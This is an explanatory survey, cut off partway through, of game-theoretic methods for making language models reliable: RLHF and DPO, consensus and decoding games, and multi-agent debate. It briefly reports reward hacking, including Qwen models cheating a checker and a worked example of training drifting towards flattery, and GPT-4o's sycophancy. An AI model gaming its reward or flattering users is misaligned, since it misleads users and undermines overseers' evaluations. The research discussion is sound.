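# Game-theoretic methods for making language models more reliable: adversarial training, cooperative learning and mechanism design

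## Reliability, games and incentives: the ideas the methods share

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other decision-makers do. Some researchers use game theory to make language models more reliable. They set up a game between models or between roles of a single model, or they write a rule for assigning reward, and they try to make the behaviour they want the strategy that earns the most reward.

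### Five properties under one name

"Reliable" covers at least five measurable properties of a language model, and a model can have one without the others.

- Accuracy is the share of answers that match the ground truth, meaning the correct answer as known independently of whoever does the grading. A cook asks how many grams are in an ounce and gets the right number.
- Consistency means the same answer however, and however often, one puts the question. Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* has the example of a friend whose answer to "What's the capital of Peru?" disagrees with his answer to "Is Lima the capital of Peru?"
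- Calibrated confidence means that stated probabilities match success rates. If a model claims to be 80% sure of each of a hundred quiz answers, about eighty should be right.
- Safe behaviour under hostile input: a stranger tells a clinic's chatbot that he is the head doctor and wants a patient's address, and the chatbot withholds it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that obtain the output the model should have withheld.
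- Good behaviour that survives optimisation against an imperfect judge, where a judge is any model or person whose verdict on an output serves as the reward or the evaluation. After long training on users' approval, the model still tells a café owner that her figures don't add up.

A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by answering "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these and other properties separately in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36, three score 0.04, and five failures score 1 again, because the measure is designed to ignore accuracy. Over the two years,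 accuracy climbed but the overall reliability score rose only a little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Calibration improved noticeably, but confidence scores got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones on GAIA, a benchmark of web-browsing and file-handling tasks.

The study covers two benchmarks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other work. It uses "robustness" to mean tolerance of paraphrases and broken tools and doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so its result isn't evidence about jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Many results in this field are easy to misquote in the same way.

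### How post-training turns a reward into behaviour

A language model that has only had its initial training on web text simply continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then produces stray web text about executive orders and plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2 built from Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops. The further training that produces this change is called post-training.

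Post-training usually begins with imitation of example answers and then uses reinforcement learning, which treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The training program repeatedly samples several answers to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less. The search is narrower than the phrase "trial and error" suggests, because exploration mostly means sampling several plausible continuations from the current model (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*).

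The score can come from a checker, a program that compares the answer with a known result or runs code against tests. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 earns 1 for replying 77 and 0 for anything else. Most requests have no such test, so the score comes from a judge instead, often a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%.

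Left alone, the optimiser will push the policy wherever the score is highest, including into gibberish. Most recipes therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over answers y drawn from the policy π, and β sets the price. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Suppose a user asks whether her business plan is any good. The reference model is blunt 80% of the time and flatters 20% of the time, and the judge, wrongly, scores flattery one point higher. With β = 1 the optimal policy flatters 40% of the time. With β = 0.25 it flatters 93% of the time. The penalty slows the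 drift towards high scores whether or not the scores are right.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula that common term cancels, which leaves a loss that one can compute directly from preference pairs, each with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r:

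loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)] )

Training widens the gap between the two log-ratios. Lambert points out that because only the gap counts, the probability of both answers can fall, with the rejected answer's falling faster, and some of the freed probability may go to answers that nobody rated. Still, DPO is far simpler to run than reinforcement learning, and it suits game-based methods because a game with a winner and a loser produces preference pairs as a by-product.

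Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is computed, without doing the task better. Lambert considers some of this unavoidable with a learned judge, because the judge's score is at best correlated with what users want, so the score keeps climbing while quality peaks and then falls. In April 2025, after an update, OpenAI's GPT-4o warmly agreed with a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet".

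Lambert's claim that models are robust to over-optimisation in the domains where checkers work now seems too generous. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked the true reward while models trained against a checker. In four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, cheating began just as the true reward levelled off or fell, though other models in the same experiments did not cheat. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further and calls such failures a structural consequence of optimising stand-in objectives with capable models, but its evidence comes from small, deliberately simple grid worlds.

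In all these cases the judge is fixed while the optimiser searches for its weaknesses. Game theory offers two remedies. Designers can let the judge or an opponent adapt too, or they can change the payoffs so that maximising them means behaving well.

### Two equilibria, one of them false

A game has players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. For example, a supervisor asks an answerer and a checker, who cannot confer, for the capital of Australia. The supervisor gives each of them one point if they agree, and a second point if their shared answer later proves correct. The correct answer is Canberra, and the common mistake is Sydney. The table lists the answerer's payoff first.

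| | Checker says Canberra | Checker says Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer says Canberra | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Answerer says Sydney | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the checker says Canberra, the answerer's best response is Canberra, which scores 2 rather than 0. If the checker says Sydney, the best response is Sydney, which scores 1 rather than 0. The checker's payoffs are the same. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. This table has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, one where both say Canberra and one where both say Sydney. In the Sydney equilibrium, both players give a false answer and would score higher if both switched to Canberra, but a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

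The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection. The outcome depends on what each player expects the other to say. If the answerer thinks the checker will say Canberra with probability q, then saying Canberra has an expected payoff of 2q and saying Sydney has one of 1 − q, so Canberra is the better choice only when q is above 1/3. (There is a third equilibrium in which both players randomise, each saying Canberra with probability exactly 1/3.) The bonus for truth lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If each player thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will say Sydney, then q is 0.3 and both do best to say Sydney too.

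If nobody can find out the right answer, the supervisor has to remove the bonus. Both kinds of agreement then have a payoff of 1, the threshold moves to 1/2, and the payoffs no longer favour Canberra. Any method that rewards only agreement has this problem. One remedy is to penalise players for moving away from their initial beliefs, as the consensus game between two ways of querying one model does. Without that penalty, Quanta Magazine notes, the two sides could agree that Barack Obama was born in Delhi and still earn their points. The penalty works much like a KL penalty and has a similar weakness, since it favours the correct answer only where the initial beliefs already leaned towards it.

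### Kinds of game, and mechanisms

The Canberra game is non-zero-sum, meaning the players can gain together or lose together. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors or in training that rewards an attacker and a defender for each other's failures. Equilibrium selection matters much less in zero-sum games, because every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies gives the same payoffs. But equilibrium guarantees only that a defender does as well as it can against the attacks the game allows. It may still do poorly against them, and the guarantee doesn't cover other attacks.

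Human preferences can also be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits their choices, which makes the assumption behind both the Bradley–Terry model and standard DPO false. Nash learning from human feedback, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) survey in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, instead compares two policies by how often raters prefer one to the other, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average.

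In a sequential game, one player moves and the other sees the move before replying. The leader-and-follower version is called a Stackelberg game. If the answerer goes first in the Canberra game, the checker's best reply is to match, so an answerer who looks ahead picks Canberra for 2 points over Sydney for 1. This order of moves removes the false outcome, at least between players who look ahead. It only works with the truth bonus, because without the bonus the answerer earns the same for either answer.

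A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the participants' reports or actions into rewards or decisions. It is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a best strategy for each participant, given stated assumptions. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 should bid £100. If she bids £90, she pays no less when she wins, and she misses out on the painting if a rival bids £95. If she bids £110, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between £100 and £110, and then she overpays.

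Whether honesty is the best strategy depends on the assumptions. In the auction, honesty is best whatever the other bidders do. Under many other mechanisms, it is best only if everyone else is honest. Telling the truth is then one equilibrium among several, and agreeing on a wrong answer such as Sydney can be another. Proper scoring rules give the best expected score for stating the probability one actually believes. They need no second player, but someone must eventually learn the correct answer.

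Language models don't always respond to such rules as designers intend. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested five mechanisms (messages, contracts, payments, penalties and a mediator) with six models on 1,535 formal games. Without a mechanism, the models averaged 0.44 on a measure of equilibrium play and 0.62 on a measure of reaching the best joint outcome. The mechanisms improved joint outcomes overall. But in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38% and messages raised it to 26%. Models often went straight after hearing that the other side would swerve. Going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, but both sides could reason this way and crash.

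### When the players are networks in training

In training, gradient updates take the place of the thinking ahead that payoff tables suggest. After each batch of play, the training program slightly adjusts each player's weights in the direction that would have raised that player's payoff if the others had stayed the same. In the Canberra game, let p and q be the probabilities with which the answerer and the checker say Canberra. The expected payoff to each is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and its slope in p is 3q − 1. If both players start at 0.2, the slope is −0.4, so every update makes the correct answer less likely and training ends with both saying Sydney. If both start at 0.4, the slope is 0.2 and training ends with both saying Canberra.

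Learners practically never settle at the randomising equilibrium at 1/3, because even the smallest deviation from it grows. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) proves more generally that gradient learners starting from random points almost surely fail to converge to some Nash equilibria, even in well-behaved classes of games.

Zero-sum games pose a different problem. In matching pennies, one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ, and the equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Let x be the matching player's probability of heads minus one half, and y the same for the opponent. The slope of the expected payoff is 4y for the matching player and −4x for the opponent. Players who follow these slopes circle the equilibrium, and they spiral away from it if they take simultaneous steps of any fixed size. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable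 Games* (2018) states that, in general, gradient descent need not reach a Nash equilibrium or even settle down. Some procedures do converge for a few classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games. For neural networks, however, the same paper describes finding an equilibrium as similar to finding the best possible setting of all the weights but much harder, and describes even the latter as unrealistic. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* shows that training can also settle at a stable point that isn't an equilibrium.

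A proof that honest behaviour is the equilibrium of a game applies only to idealised players. Researchers hope that training will bring a real network to that equilibrium, but they have to measure how close a given run came.

The designs built on these ideas fall into three groups. Cooperative games reward several models, or several roles of one model, for a good joint result. Adversarial games reward one model for exposing another's failures, so that each has to improve against the other. Reward rules borrowed from mechanism design give the highest reward to an honest report.

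## Reconciling a model's own answers: the consensus game

There are two ways to get a multiple-choice answer from a language model. A program can ask the question and take the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Or it can show the model each option in turn, ask whether that option is correct, and take the one with the highest probability of "correct". A consistent model would give the same answer both ways. *Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) compared the two methods on four tests, using two early models from Meta's LLaMA family with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). On average, the methods picked different options on 60% of the questions. On MMLU, a test that covers the sciences, social sciences and humanities, the 7B model's two answers differed on 69% of the questions, compared with the 75% expected from two independent random guesses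 among four options.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turns these two ways of asking into two players who score points by agreeing. Its method, equilibrium ranking, does not change the model's weights. It takes the model's probabilities as input, computes an equilibrium of the game, and ranks the candidate answers by the players' final strategies.

### The rules, and how "Nairobi" can win

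Take the question of where Barack Obama was born, with a list of candidates that includes Honolulu (the right answer) and Nairobi. A round goes like this:

1. A fair coin toss sets a label, "correct" or "incorrect".
2. The generator, which is the model when asked for an answer, sees the label and picks a candidate from the list.
3. The discriminator, which is the model when asked to assess an answer, sees the candidate but not the label, and guesses the label.
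4. Both players score 1 if the guess matches the label, and 0 if it doesn't.

Game theorists call this a signalling game, because one player has private information and can convey it only through its choice of message. Write g(y|v) for the probability that the generator picks candidate y when the label is v, and d(v|y) for the probability that the discriminator guesses v when it sees y. Each player's expected payoff is

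½ Σ_v Σ_y g(y|v) · d(v|y)

where the sums run over both labels and all candidates. Nothing in this formula depends on where Obama was born. If the generator says "Honolulu" for "correct" and "Nairobi" for "incorrect", and the discriminator reads the two names that way, both players score 1 in every round. But they also score 1 in every round if they swap the two names. The swapped code is therefore a Nash equilibrium too, as Jacob and colleagues point out, just as "Sydney" was in the Canberra game.

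Their remedy is a KL penalty towards a starting policy, g₀ or d₀, which comes from the model's own probabilities:

generator's payoff = ½ Σ_v Σ_y g(y|v) · d(v|y) − λ_G · KL(g ‖ g₀)

discriminator's payoff = ½ Σ_v Σ_y g(y|v) · d(v|y) − λ_D · KL(d ‖ d₀)

Whether the penalty rules Nairobi out depends on the size of λ and on how far the model already leans towards Honolulu.

### Starting policies and the piKL update

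To get the generator's starting policy, the program runs the model on two prompts that differ only in their endings, "Answer:" for the label "correct" and "Incorrect Answer:" for the label "incorrect". Let P(y|v) be the raw probability of candidate y after the prompt for label v. The starting policy is

g₀(y|v) ∝ P(y|v) / [P(y|correct) + P(y|incorrect)]

with the results rescaled to sum to 1 over the candidates. A candidate may be probable after either prompt just because it is a common word, and the division takes that advantage away. It also takes away the corresponding disadvantage. An absurd answer that is equally improbable after both prompts comes out level with a popular answer that is equally probable after both. This does little harm if the list holds only plausible candidates.

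The discriminator's starting policy is

d₀(v|y) ∝ P(v|y) / Σ_y′ P(v|y′)

rescaled to sum to 1 over the two labels. This corrects a model that answers "correct" to nearly everything. It changes the strength of the verdicts and leaves the order of the candidates as it was, so any change in ranking at this stage comes from the generator's side.

The players then adjust to each other by piKL, an algorithm from earlier work on game-playing programs meant to be strong but human-like. After round t the generator's new policy is

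g(y|v) ∝ exp{ [Q(y|v) + λ_G log g₀(y|v)] / [1/(η_G t) + λ_G] }

where Q(y|v) is half the average, over all rounds so far, of the discriminator's probability d(v|y), and η_G is a learning rate. The discriminator's update is the mirror image. With λ and η both at 0.1, the denominator starts at 10.1, which makes the second round's policies almost uniform. As t grows it falls towards 0.1 and the differences between candidates sharpen. Jacob and colleagues run 5,000 rounds per question. At about 40 microseconds a round that takes a fifth of a second, with no further calls to the language model.

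piKL is a no-regret algorithm: over many rounds, a player's average payoff falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have earned by an amount that shrinks to zero. It follows that the players' average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. That is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, since it allows the players' choices to be correlated and requires only that neither would gain by committing to one fixed strategy beforehand. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium proper has a proof for a slightly altered penalty, which Jacob and colleagues didn't use because the original version settled down well in practice. There is also a guarantee that each player's average policy ends within a KL distance of about 1/λ from its starting policy. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, which is loose. A player could put all its probability on an answer that started with one chance in 22,000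 and stay within it.

### A worked example

Suppose the list has two candidates, Honolulu and Chicago. The model ranks Chicago higher when asked for an answer, but ranks Honolulu higher when asked to assess each candidate. The table gives the percentages for Honolulu first.

| | Raw | After normalising | At the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's choice, label "correct" | 40 / 60 | 45 / 55 | 99.2 / 0.8 |
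| Generator's choice, label "incorrect" | 50 / 50 | 55 / 45 | 0.8 / 99.2 |
| Discriminator's probability of "correct" | 90 / 60 | 75 / 33 | 99.8 / 0.4 |

For the generator, Honolulu's share is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5) = 0.444 and Chicago's is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) = 0.545. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.449 and 0.551, so normalising has narrowed Chicago's lead. For the discriminator, Honolulu has 0.9 of the 1.5 units of "correct" probability, which is 60%, and 0.1 of the 0.5 units of "incorrect", which is 20%. Its starting probability of "correct" is therefore 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. The same calculation for Chicago gives 33%. When play begins, the generator still ranks Chicago first, while the discriminator ranks Honolulu first.

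As the number of rounds grows, the term 1/(ηt) vanishes and the update settles where

g(y|v) ∝ g₀(y|v) · exp( d(v|y) / 2λ )

and the same holds for d with the roles exchanged. With λ = 0.1 the exponential is exp(5d). The generator's starting odds on Honolulu are 0.449/0.551, or 0.81 to 1. The final discriminator policy multiplies them by exp(5 × (0.998 − 0.004)), which is about 144, and odds of 117 to 1 amount to 99.2%. The discriminator's lean towards Honolulu was stronger than the generator's lean towards Chicago, and the update carried both players to Honolulu.

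The final probabilities are meant only for ranking answers and are poor estimates of confidence. Starting policies of 45% and 75% rise to 99% or more, and this increase doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. If the discriminator's raw scores were swapped, so that Chicago got 90% and Honolulu 60%, both players would end up assigning Chicago a probability above 99%.

The penalty hasn't eliminated the false equilibrium either. With the numbers in the table, the same equations have a second solution, in which the generator picks Chicago 99.3% of the time for the label "correct" and the discriminator accepts it with probability 98.6%. The players don't reach this solution because of where they start. The exponential can shift the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148, so an answer that starts further behind than that can't overtake the other, but one that starts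 closer might. A heavier penalty would help, because setting λ above 1/4 for both players leaves a single equilibrium in any game with two candidates. But it would also hold the players near their original disagreement. With λ = 1 in this example, the generator would pick Honolulu 50.1% of the time.

### What the game added on LLaMA

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, base models from 2023, so their results are dated. With ordinary ranking, the smaller model scored 30.4% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the six multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge consists of hard grade-school science questions, RACE-High of reading passages from English exams for high-school students, and HHH of 200 questions about which of several replies is most helpful, honest and harmless. The last column gives the score when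 answers are ranked by the generator's final policy, then the score when they are ranked by the discriminator's.

| Test and model | Generator, raw | Generator, normalised | Discriminator | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.4 / 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 44.9 / 45.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.7 / 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.1 / 61.4 |
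| RACE-High, 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.3 / 56.4 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.1 / 62.8 |
| HHH, 7B | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 / 71.5 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 / 61.1 |

Much of the headline gain comes before the game is played. On ARC-Challenge with the 7B model, equilibrium ranking beats ordinary ranking by 11.4 points, and 9.2 of those come from normalising the generator. On MMLU with the same model, the discriminator alone does slightly better than the equilibrium. A fair measure of the game's own contribution is its margin over the better of its two ingredients, the normalised generator and the discriminator. When the discriminator's final policy ranks the answers, that margin is between 1.4 and 3.9 points in ten of the twelve pairings of test and model, and negative in the other two. A gain of a few points is worth the fifth of a second of arithmetic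 it takes. The game also beats multiplying the generator's and the discriminator's probabilities, which gained a tenth of a point on ARC-Challenge with the 7B model.

The comparisons with much larger models need the same care. Jacob and colleagues note that LLaMA-7B with equilibrium ranking outscores the published ARC-Challenge results of LLaMA-65B (56.0) and Google's PaLM-540B (53.0). LLaMA-7B with normalisation alone also outscores them, at 56.5. The larger models' published scores don't include normalisation, which might well have raised them. On ARC-Easy, the companion test, the 7B model's best equilibrium score of 71.6 beats the 68.2 that Jacob and colleagues got when they reran ordinary ranking, but falls short of the 72.8 that Meta had published for the same model and method.

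The game's clear failure is on HHH with the 13B model, where it answered 61.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.2% for the discriminator and 57.9% for the normalised generator. That is about 16 fewer correct answers than the discriminator gave alone. The worked example suggests why this can happen: the player with the stronger initial preference tends to prevail, whether or not it is right. Cutting λ_G to 0.01 and raising λ_D to 1 keeps the discriminator close to its initial preferences and lets the generator move towards them. This raised the score to 70.6%, but choosing that setting depends on knowing in advance which role to trust.

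The game added almost nothing to simpler methods on open-ended questions. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the program sampled 20 worked solutions to each problem and combined their final answers. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, scored 14.7% with the 7B model and 22.5% with the 13B model. Weighting the solutions by the equilibrium discriminator scored 15.1% and 23.0%, but these gains were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the 13B model scored 33.1% with the single most probable answer and 39.8% with the equilibrium generator. The discriminator alone scored 39.1%, a difference also within the spread between runs.

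### Candidate lists and shared mistakes

Equilibrium ranking can only choose from a list of candidate answers. In a multiple-choice test, the list comes with the question. For open questions, the program samples candidates from the model, and if none of them is right, no equilibrium will be either. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, defend methods of this kind by arguing that choosing from a finite pool is already the dominant way to improve answers at the time of use. Systems that sample several replies and keep the best one do this, as do agents that pick one tool from a menu. The defence is good for short answers but weaker for an essay or a long program, where every sample may be right in one place and wrong in another.

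*Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) does not need a list of candidate answers. The procedure starts from a row of blanks, and a model trained to fill in missing words revises them until the text reaches an equilibrium. In one example, 48 blanks became two well-formed sentences that nearly matched the reference answer. But the score depends on the starting point, because different starting points can lead to different equilibria, so the selection problem returns on a far larger scale with free text.

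Another objection is that two roles of one model tend to share its mistakes. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a generator that is told to answer correctly but gives a wrong answer. The discriminator scores 0 if it honestly judges the answer wrong and 1 if it calls it correct. They conclude that the game isn't incentive compatible and propose having several different models assess the answer instead. Their argument leaves out the payoff's KL penalty, so it overstates the case against the version that Jacob and colleagues ran, though not by much. At λ = 0.1 the two roles could still agree on Chicago despite the penalty, and if both start with the same misconception, the penalty discourages them from abandoning it.

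Nguyen and Tran-Thanh similarly object that consensus methods optimize for agreement or correctness without limiting harm. Their method still chooses from a finite list of answers, but instead of seeking agreement, it selects the most helpful answer whose estimated risk, measured against a safe fallback such as a refusal, stays under a cap.

### The Bayesian Decoding Game

Zhang and colleagues keep the generator and the discriminator, which they call a verifier, but change how the players score and how they learn. A player scores when both rank the candidates in the same order, and loses points for the largest gap between the two players' probabilities for any candidate. The new scoring doesn't help select a good equilibrium, because any order is an equilibrium if both players adopt it. Four candidates can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, so whether the players reach a good equilibrium again depends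 on their starting policies.

The learning rule has a shorter memory. In the consensus game each player responds to the average of everything the other has done. In the Bayesian Decoding Game it responds only to the other's latest policy. The main text also replaces the anchor: the formula pulls each player towards its own previous policy, where piKL pulls it towards the starting one. This is a bigger change than it looks. Small shifts in one direction can accumulate with nothing to draw the player back, so the result depends on stopping in time, which the program does once the orders match and the gap is small. (A variant in the appendix restores the anchor to the starting policy.)

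Zhang and colleagues report that their game usually settles within 100 rounds, and show a case in which the consensus game needed 3,000. Since 5,000 rounds of the consensus game take a fifth of a second, this saves little time in practice. Their convergence proof also assumes, without proving it, that each player moves closer to the other by at least a fixed fraction in every round. Their comparison lists the consensus game as having no convergence guarantee, although Jacob and colleagues state one for average play.

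A second stage looks for answers that seem right but aren't, which Zhang and colleagues call specious. After the players settle, the program labels the top half of the candidates correct and the bottom half incorrect. It then adds a separate clarity score and increases its weight until a candidate labeled incorrect outranks one labeled correct. Suppose the lowest "correct" candidate has a correctness score of 0.55 and a clarity of 0.3, and the highest "incorrect" one has 0.45 and 0.8. Once clarity carries more than a sixth of the weight, the second overtakes the first, and the program flags both as doubtful. This is a sensible test for borderline cases, but a clearly worded false answer that the model is confident in would stay at the top. The method also labels two of four options correct even when only one is.

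The Bayesian Decoding Game is slightly more accurate on average than the consensus game. Its accuracy across MMLU, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and RACE-High with both LLaMA models averages 60.1%, compared with 59.0% for the consensus game and 50.6% for ordinary generative ranking. Its best result is on ARC-Easy with the 7B model, where it scores 75.3% and the consensus game scores 71.5%. With the 13B model, it scores lower than the consensus game on RACE-High (60.3% to 62.8%) and GSM8K (22.7% to 23.0%). On MMLU with the 7B model, it scores 40.5%, about the same as the plain discriminator's 40.4%.

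The difference of 1.1 points is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues took the baseline scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods. When two teams applied the same ordinary ranking to LLaMA-7B on ARC-Easy, their scores differed by 4.6 points, more than the Bayesian Decoding Game's largest gain over the consensus game.

### Newer models

*From Self-Check to Consensus* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2025), the NeurIPS version, reports that the game improves the MMLU score of DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, by 12.4%. This may be a relative improvement rather than a gain in percentage points, because the 2024 version reports a 5.2-point rise, from 41.7 to 46.9, as a 12.5% improvement.

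No one seems to have published a replication of either game on a current frontier reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The closest test is by Chen and colleagues, who ran equilibrium ranking as a baseline on three open models of about 7 billion parameters, including a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They were testing a rival method, which they report improves accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods.

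The gap has practical causes. The game needs the probability that a model assigns to an answer someone else has supplied, and companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal it. A reasoning model's answer also depends on the reasoning it writes first, so finding a candidate answer's probability requires averaging over many samples of that reasoning. Those samples are enough for a majority vote, which did about as well as the game on GSM8K.

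## Training several models to work together

The consensus game does not change a model's weights, and its two roles exchange only probabilities. Models can also exchange full written answers, and training can then update the weights of every participating model when the group does well.

### Discussion without training

Researchers had language models exchange answers before they trained models to do so. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used three copies of ChatGPT. Each copy answers a question alone, then reads the other copies' answers and updates its own over a set number of rounds. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy counts 225 gems and another counts 595. After reading the other solution, the first copy changes its answer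 to 560 and then to the correct 595. Researchers call this method multi-agent debate, although no copy has a side to defend. Debate between opposed sides before a judge is a different design.

A single copy scored 67.0% on arithmetic problems, a majority vote among copies scored 69.0%, and discussion scored 81.8%. The scores on grade-school maths were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, but discussion's lead over the vote was about as large as the margin of error. Du and colleagues also found the copies rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more likely to stick to their own answers led to longer discussions and better final answers.

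Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that most of the improvement from combining models comes from the vote, not the discussion. They gave seven tests to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B. A single copy averaged 72%, a vote among five independent answers 76.9%, and the best form of discussion 73.8%. With more discussion, that form's score fell to 71.1% after three rounds and 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote scored 72.4% and the best discussion 69.9%. The vote scored higher even though it used five answers per question and the discussions used fifteen.

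The vote didn't win on every test. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, Qwen scored 85.7% with discussion and 83.0% with the vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports a similar split when comparing two rules for ending a discussion. Requiring consensus worked 2.8% better than voting on knowledge tasks, while voting worked 13.2% better on reasoning tasks.

### Why talk alone may not help

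Choi and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model in which each copy keeps a count for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its count. After each round, each copy adds one to the count of every answer it has just seen, including its own.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five copies starts with a count of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. Each is then right with probability 3/5. On average, three of the five first answers are right, so adding them to the counts gives an average of 6 and 4, and the probability of a right answer still averages 6/10. If all five are right it rises to 8/10, and if only one is right it falls to 4/10, but over many questions the rises and falls cancel out. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that this property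 holds in every round if the copies whose answers an agent receives are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself.

In this example, each copy is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote of five independent copies is right 68.3% of the time. If the copies discuss for one round before voting, the vote's accuracy falls to 66.7%, because they have all heard the same answers and now tend to make the same mistakes.

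In the experiments, the individual copies' average accuracy did stay nearly flat from round to round. But the model counts answers and ignores the arguments for them. A sound derivation may persuade more copies than a faulty one, in which case a right answer should carry more weight than the model gives it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if copies weight each other's answers by stated confidence and confidence correlates with correctness. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats the martingale result as complementary to an earlier proof that discussion can beat voting under certain conditions.

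Choi and colleagues also tried intervening in the discussion. When they locked in every right answer as soon as a copy gave it, average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, but this requires the answer key. Steering the copies towards the majority's answer doesn't require the key, and it raised accuracy to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. The discussion lacked information about which answers the copies should adopt, and training can supply some of it.

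### A reward for what happens next

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained copies of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, to discuss. Two copies answer a question, read each other's answers and revise, for three turns in all. A verifier, which is a separate model trained on problems with known results, estimates the probability that each answer is right. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both copies. An answer given at turn t earns

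[own score + Σ γ^(t′−t) · (average score of all copies at turn t′)] / Σ γ^(t′−t)

where the sum in the numerator runs over later turns, the one in the denominator also includes turn t, and γ sets how much later turns count. Take two turns and γ = 1. A partial attempt that scores 0.2, but helps the copies to an average of 0.8 on the next turn, earns 0.5. A more plausible answer that scores 0.6 and misleads them to an average of 0.3 earns 0.45.

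Park and colleagues use a toy game to show why both copies should learn at once. A player earns 0.6 a turn by working alone, or 0.4 by sharing a half-formed idea. If both share on the first turn, each earns 1 on the second. Sharing therefore loses 0.2 on the first turn and, if the partner also shares, gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on the second. If the partner shares with probability π, sharing is worthwhile only when 0.4π is at least 0.2, so π must be at least 1/2. The Canberra game has the same kind of threshold. A model that trains against an unhelpful fixed partner learns to work alone, but two models that learn together can raise each other's π.

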